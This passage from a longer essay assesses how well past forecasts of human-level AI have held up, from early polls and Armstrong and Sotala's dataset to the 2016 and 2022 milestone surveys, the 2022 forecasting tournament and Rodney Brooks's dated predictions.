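The 50 years ended in 2022, by which time the first group had been wrong for three decades. The middle group was also wrong by any demanding definition of "adult human level", a term the poll left undefined. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and soon earned a D on Bryan Caplan's economics exam, so a lenient judge might say the middle group was nearly right. The 42% who expected a longer wait have been right so far. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so the poll can't show whether the 42% had good reasons or were lucky.

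The poll is good evidence that early researchers were not all as optimistic as Simon. Sixty-three people answered the question, far more than the handful whose public predictions from before 1980 survive. Their median estimate was 50 years, slightly longer than the 45 years that researchers gave in 2016. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll, and Michie's article gives little information about how the respondents were chosen.

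Michie thought there was no objective basis for forecasting the rate of progress, and offered the poll only as a sample of opinion. He also described a problem that might have made a researcher in 1972 cautious. Equations describe a journey to the Moon almost completely, so a computer could guide a spacecraft there, but a robot sent to the tobacconist's might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked.

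### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether published predictions follow a pattern. Two other researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if the predictor named one, and the median member's date for a group of experts. Some predictions were for machines below or above human level, and he left those dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common.

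Applying these rules required judgement. Someone who wrote "within thirty years" in 2000 might have meant 2030, or any time up to then, with a midpoint of 2015. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be given dates 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

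Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 dates, or 36%, were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala treat the cluster as weak evidence for this explanation. The dates were also widely scattered, and experts' dates often differed by 50 years, so most of the experts had to be wrong whatever happened.

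The study's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 34% put human-level machines 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 it classed as non-expert.

This result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The study had apparently used a column that recorded how people justified their dates, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. An AI researcher could therefore count as a non-expert for giving reasons, while a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Rodney Brooks were in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

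Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field. The last column gives AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, and AGI researchers and futurists account for much of the cluster. But the last column includes only 41 people, with six in each of the bottom two rows. The differences also don't show which group is more accurate.

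### Do people predict AI for the end of their own lives?

In 2007 Long Bets co-founder Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people expect a technology that could save them from death to arrive just before they would die. Under this law, people who expect to live to 80 would predict human-level AI in 50 years if they are 30 and in 20 years if they are 60.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would fall that close by chance if the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, so 22% is weak evidence that people tend to predict dates near the end of their own lives. AI Impacts checked whether older people predicted shorter waits and found a correlation between age and predicted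 wait of −0.017, which is practically zero. If everyone had the same life expectancy and predicted the year of their own expected death, the correlation would be −1.

The weaker claim that most people expect to live to see human-level AI could still be true. Anyone under about 55 who predicts it in 20 years can expect to live to see it, even if they didn't consider their own death when making the prediction.

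### Why failed predictions look alike

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. Their predicted waits for human-level machines were similar to those in the whole collection, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent predictions had the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds a flaw in this argument. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted when AI would arrive, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2005 only three of the nine dates had passed, two from the first group and one from the second. The average wait in those failed predictions was 13 years, compared with 20 for all nine. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the rest even if people's habits never change. Similar waits would suggest that newer predictions differ from older ones.

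AI Impacts also directly compared old and new predictions, using the 65 that remained after it removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. But all six from before 1980 had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

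People in 1995 and 2010 both expected to wait about 30 years for human-level AI, and sensible forecasters could have given the same answer both times. If someone thinks AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 34 years, and after a decade without success it is still 34. Most of the predictions were also made within 20 years of each other, which leaves little time for opinions to change.

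### Does the record count against 2050?

The failed predictions say very little about whether 2050 is too early. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, every date before 2026 was wrong. If it arrives in 2300, every date before 2026 was also wrong. The number of failed guesses is the same in both cases, so it can't favour one over the other. (The years of unsuccessful research do count for something, and base-rate forecasts already include them.)

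The record also favours people who expected slow progress, because predictions that were too early fail first, and nobody can show that a prediction was too late until human-level AI exists. Public bets on AI have the opposite bias, since their early results favour the side expecting fast progress.

The pioneers' failures are less independent than they look, because the early optimists were a small group who shared ideas. When Minsky made his 1961 prediction, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him. If five independent forecasters each gave a 60% chance, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five failures would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The pioneers' failures are weaker evidence because they are closer to one mistake than to five.

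Published predictions also overrepresent people with exciting forecasts. According to AI Impacts, surveys usually gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. MIRI's collection has a further bias, since Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 remaining predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or one blogger's series of interviews. Most early AI papers contained no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one.

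### Which mistakes do forecasters still make?

Early optimists judged progress from programs that played games and solved simple problems. Some thought a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all human thought. The optimists also badly underestimated how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

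Forecasts based on computing power, such as Ajeya Cotra's, avoid that mistake, but like Moravec's they are reliable only if the remaining progress depends mostly on work and money rather than new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala call the first kind of progress "grind" and the second "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, as they do when they schedule a large project, but they can't predict insight. Many of the predictors Armstrong and Sotala studied never argued that the remaining work was mostly grind. Cotra did at least publish her inputs and give a range of estimates, so others could identify the worst input within six years.

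Forecasts based on METR's task horizons rest on better evidence than Simon had, but they still extrapolate from tasks that suit computers to tasks that may not. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step to an intelligent one. Today's systems are far from simple, so the comparison is imperfect, but a trend in software tasks could similarly mislead people about physical work.

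Critics in the 1960s recognised some of the field's limitations. Shannon said in 1961 that computers struggled with pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and that these might require a different kind of machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in detail in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right. Muehlhauser guesses that a careful analyst at the time would have sided with the sceptics, though he admits hindsight makes this hard to judge.

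Surveys still rely on opinion. According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about human-level AI. But modern surveys avoid two of the old problems by asking for probabilities and by inviting thousands of researchers, not just those who want to make a prediction. The dates volunteered by well-known people have improved much less. In November 2023, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass the smartest human in three years, a deadline that falls next month.

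Forecasters now get some feedback from shorter-term questions. Of 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Some forecasters also make it easy to see how their views have changed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the AI Futures Project lists how its views changed over nine months and says that it can't confidently predict a specific year. Good also changed his mind, but readers had to compare his publications from 1959, 1962 and 1970 to see it.

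## How have forecasts of the steps along the way turned out?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many forecasters also predicted smaller, earlier steps. In 2016, researchers gave a pooled date of 2061 for machines surpassing humans at every task. They also estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, and expected 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended this summer.

One date on the long-range curve has also passed. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, and machines still can't. This outcome barely tests the forecast. It had a 90% chance under that forecast and would have had a 99% chance under a forecast of 1%, so it favours the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1.

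### The milestones of 2016

The table compares eight of the survey's dates with later evidence. Truck driving, retail work and surgery come from its questions about occupations, and the rest come from the list of milestones.

| What machines would do | 50% date | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Late: unmet in 2023, and robot hands have improved very slowly |
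| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Unmet in a 2023 grading, but language models have improved greatly since |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Met in 2023, about three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Due next year; driverless taxis still rely on remote staff |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due; researchers surveyed in 2022 said 2032 |
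| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably more than 20 years early |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

Only a few dozen people considered each milestone. Thirty answered the laundry question, for example, and 27 the one about bestsellers.

The 2023 grades come from Alexander's article *Through a Glass Darkly* in Asterisk magazine, which covers all 32 milestones. His forecast years differ a little from the paper's, with 2051 for the Putnam and 2046 for the bestseller, because he used the respondents' median answers, while the paper's dates come from averaged curves. For school essays, he lists 2023 and so called the forecast exactly right, but the paper's figure of 9.6 years gives early 2026.

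Alexander found that respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and he saw no bias. His count included milestones reached ahead of dates that were still in the future, but it could not yet include any that would miss such dates. A fairer check counts only the eight milestones due by the end of 2023, using the paper's dates where it gives them. By his grades, machines had reached four of the eight, which is the expected number if each had a 50% chance of being reached by its date.

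The four milestones that machines had reached were winning at poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and answering simple factual questions. The four they had missed were laundry and three feats at video games. Machines had also already reached five milestones due between 2024 and 2026, all of which involved writing text or code. He marks two more as met in one table and unmet in another. The respondents were about right on average, but language came sooner than they expected, while games and laundry were taking longer.

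Some milestones may be overdue only because nobody tried to reach them. Survey respondents estimated when a milestone would become feasible, but Alexander graded whether anyone had achieved it. He found only one milestone, beating the best human players of Angry Birds, that machines had not reached by the year respondents were 90% sure it would be feasible. Perhaps a well-funded laboratory could have built such a system by then but saw no reason to.

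The same excuse is harder to make for laundry, because many companies want to sell household robots. The laundry milestone requires a robot to work as fast as a shop worker, but Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the makers of humanoid robots had yet to demonstrate any practical work, and that the grasping in their videos was painfully slow.

The Putnam forecast is probably the largest error on the list. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, 25 years before the date forecast for the Putnam. The Olympiad is for school pupils, requires less advanced mathematics than the Putnam, and awards gold to many entrants besides the winner. But both contests set hard problems with known solutions, and by 2022 researchers had already moved their Putnam forecast to 2027. If AI succeeds at the Putnam by 2027, the 2016 forecast will have been off by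 at least 23 years.

### Asking again in 2022

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the forecasts turned out much less accurate. Alexander counts nine milestones that machines had reached by 2023, all sooner than researchers had expected. For eight of them, researchers had given less than a 10% chance of their being reached by then.

Machines had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened, and doubted their own knowledge. That can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. Researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

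The forecasters were hardly better at predicting the order in which milestones would arrive. The correlation between how soon they expected a milestone and how soon it arrived was 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents weren't picturing a particular year, but felt that a task was easy, fairly hard or very hard and chose a number of years to match. If someone says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the milestone is reached in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had always given the same wait.

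His lists contain another sign of this habit. For the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 dates fall in 2026, exactly ten years ahead. For the 2022 survey, 16 of the 32 fall in 2027, exactly five years ahead, and they include Putnam-level mathematics, poker, laundry and assembling any Lego set. Such different problems are unlikely to all be due in the same year by coincidence. The 2016 questionnaire may have encouraged round numbers, because some people got a question about the chance that a task would be achieved by 2026.

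The exceptions were the milestones that had seemed furthest away. Between the surveys, the forecast date moved 29 years earlier for proving publishable theorems, 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 14 years earlier for writing a bestseller. The researchers revised these forecasts in response to what they had seen, and they were clearly right to do so for the Putnam.

### The tournament of 2022

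Experts in machine learning have no special training in forecasting, so skilled forecasters might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with many nearer-term events.

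Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Over four stages they argued, revised their forecasts and wrote up their reasons, and most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

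Prizes for accuracy don't work for questions about 2050 or 2100, because few people will change their behaviour for a payment that far off. The organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but those who expect the others to be wrong gain nothing by saying so.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, describes the tournament's two main questions about human-level AI. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In the other, they forecast the year of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly.

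| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | Median year for "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the first question and nine the second, so their row is much less reliable than the others. Over the tournament, discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the question about Bostrom by 42% but tripled the spread of the AI experts' answers.

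The superforecasters' long-range answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance of the same before 2100. The second period includes the first, so its chance can't be lower. If the same 78 people answered both questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves. Hadshar notes that nobody was paid for accuracy in this survey, and people may have answered quickly.

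By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
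| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI on all four tests, the superforecasters by more. Each test alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the tests were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But the combined evidence is much weaker than that, because all four tests measure what language models learned to do in the same three years.

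Across the 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate overall, partly because the experts made larger errors on climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram when it was still $7.50.

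The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they knew the subject, or because experts tend to expect new technology to arrive soon. It is hard to tell which from the tournament, since the AI experts and the climate experts were different people.

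### Shorter contests

An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of test scores from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting competitions. After the first year, the actual scores on tests such as MATH were higher than the forecasters had expected, at levels they had thought very unlikely. Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had made the same mistake. He then published his own forecasts for the second year, which ended in June 2023.

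According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning that outcomes most closely matched their stated probabilities. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. The superforecasters at Hypermind kept underestimating progress and missed by the most. One bad year could have been bad luck, but they should have been adjusting their method after the second.

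The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts may also be underestimating AI progress. One question asks for the best score that AI will reach by 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts and notes that experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

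A median doesn't show the individual forecasts, some of which may turn out to be right. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% on that test, and the institute plans to find out which panellists were most accurate and what they believe about other subjects. In the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had predicted nine months earlier.

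Readers have to check what a panel's numbers refer to. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it presented one result. The question had asked panellists to predict a later collective judgement, but readers could easily mistake the answers for the probability of the event itself.

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict how AI would develop that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the pooled answer was about right on test scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey helps to track the view that AI will soon automate its own research. The people who chose to answer probably followed AI closely,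 and many may already have expected fast progress. They also had to predict only one year ahead, starting from up-to-date scores.

### Brooks's predictions to 2050

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about robot hands came up earlier, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

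| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A talking assistant that keeps track of context over the long term | In laboratories no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Fluent, but without lasting memory |
| A laboratory robot that can find its way around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | No demonstration that includes even a single step |
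| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of any one task |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major American city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with human help |
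| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well, though they had been a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. They were far more accurate than the car industry's. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made in 2017 or earlier. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late.

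Brooks scores his own predictions, and their form makes a good score easier to get. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date. If no robot ever helps an old person out of bed, "no earlier than 2028" will still count as correct. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record so far. His dates therefore can't be compared directly with the survey's 50% dates, which can turn out too early or too late.

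His comments are more informative than the score because he says when an event is running later than he had imagined. He now thinks robots that care for old people are "much, much further away" than 2028. He had hoped governments would see how many people would soon need care and pay for the basic research, but they didn't. He also predicted electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, so he considers the prediction sound but its date wildly optimistic.

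Waymo is the hardest case to score. Brooks concedes that its San Francisco service looks and feels like the driverless taxi service he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived eight years before then. He doesn't count this as simply a miss, because remote staff still give the cars instructions when they get stuck. He invented a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but secretly depend on people. He has a point, since in 2018 the companies were promising cars that needed no human help. But a passenger in a taxi with no driver may reasonably think the prediction failed, and an independent judge might agree.

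Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that researchers had already published its key idea. The paper behind today's language models had appeared in June 2017. He says that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the big thing would be language models. His prediction was right, but it was too general to help anyone foresee a program that writes essays.

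In the summer of 2026, Brooks simplified his list. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their dates had passed, all in his own favour or as too optimistic. For the prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his standard and counted Waymo's kind of service. His early verdict is still very likely right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 during 2027, and in May 2026 it had pulled back from motorways after several safety incidents. The concession is generous but doesn't hurt his score, and he keeps the strict standard for the 2032 prediction, where the looser one would count against him.

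That leaves 19 predictions open. Five are of the "not in my lifetime" kind, and none of the others comes due before 2030.

### Which steps came early and which came late?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests. Researchers did in 2022, as did both groups in the tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters did two years running. When forecasters have been wrong about robots, they have mostly expected progress too soon. Robots are behind the survey's dates for laundry, and even Brooks, who is known as a pessimist, expected more progress in the home than there has been.

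The record for physical work is mixed, though. Self-driving taxis came much later than the executives had promised but, if Waymo counts, much sooner than Brooks had allowed. AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than the pooled forecast, so not all real-world use is behind schedule. Software can reach a new customer in minutes, whereas a taxi service has to buy cars and win permission city by city. The delays are clearest where somebody has to build a machine that handles physical objects.

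Machines will surpass humans at every task only when they master the hardest one, so a forecast of that date depends more on errors about the later steps than on errors about the early ones. Suppose Gita expects machines to master desk work in 2045 and physical work in 2060. If they master desk work in 2030, she was wrong by 15 years, but her date for every task changes only if that success also speeds up robotics. If they master physical work five years later than she expected, her date for every task moves to 2065.

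The 23-year error on the Putnam is good evidence that researchers in 2016 misjudged how machines would learn mathematics. But by the same reasoning as above, it doesn't follow that the 2061 forecast was also 23 years too late. The early errors matter much more for a definition that excludes physical work, such as the institute's.

### Does a good short-range record help over decades?

The tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether accurate forecasters share a view of the distant future that other people could adopt. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the main risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. On the whole, the most accurate quarter was about as worried as the least accurate.

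The best short-range forecasters might still turn out to be better at long range too. This result compares their short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, and nobody will know which of those beliefs were accurate until much later. But if these forecasters were much better at predicting the distant future, one might expect their estimates to have diverged from everyone else's, and they hadn't.

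The comparison is also crude. If all 169 people took part, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and carbon capture as well as AI, so a forecaster who understood AI unusually well could have lost that advantage through poor forecasts on other topics, such as the price of hydrogen.

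Some of what makes people accurate over three years may mislead them over thirty. Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the present trend would continue, did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming that little will change is an excellent way to predict most things three years ahead, but using that assumption to predict whether machines will surpass people by 2050 presupposes that they won't.

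Combining forecasts helped at short range. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's answer, a large improvement, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. It is unknown whether the gain lasts over decades. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it couldn't correct the forecasts on the AI tests because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

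There is a little evidence about AI questions in particular. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat Laplace's base-rate rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. So the crowd knows something about AI, though less than about other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder. Most of the questions were about the next few months or years.

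*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends running frequent contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and keeping separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The results would soon show who keeps making the same mistake, as Hypermind's superforecasters did, and would also show which early signs come before larger advances. But even a hundred good one-year forecasts can't show that someone knows how long the last and hardest tasks will take.

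The tournament's next results are due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the AI experts, who gave it nine times the probability, but the opposite result would barely favor the superforecasters, because both groups thought it unlikely by then. They disagree mainly about 2050.
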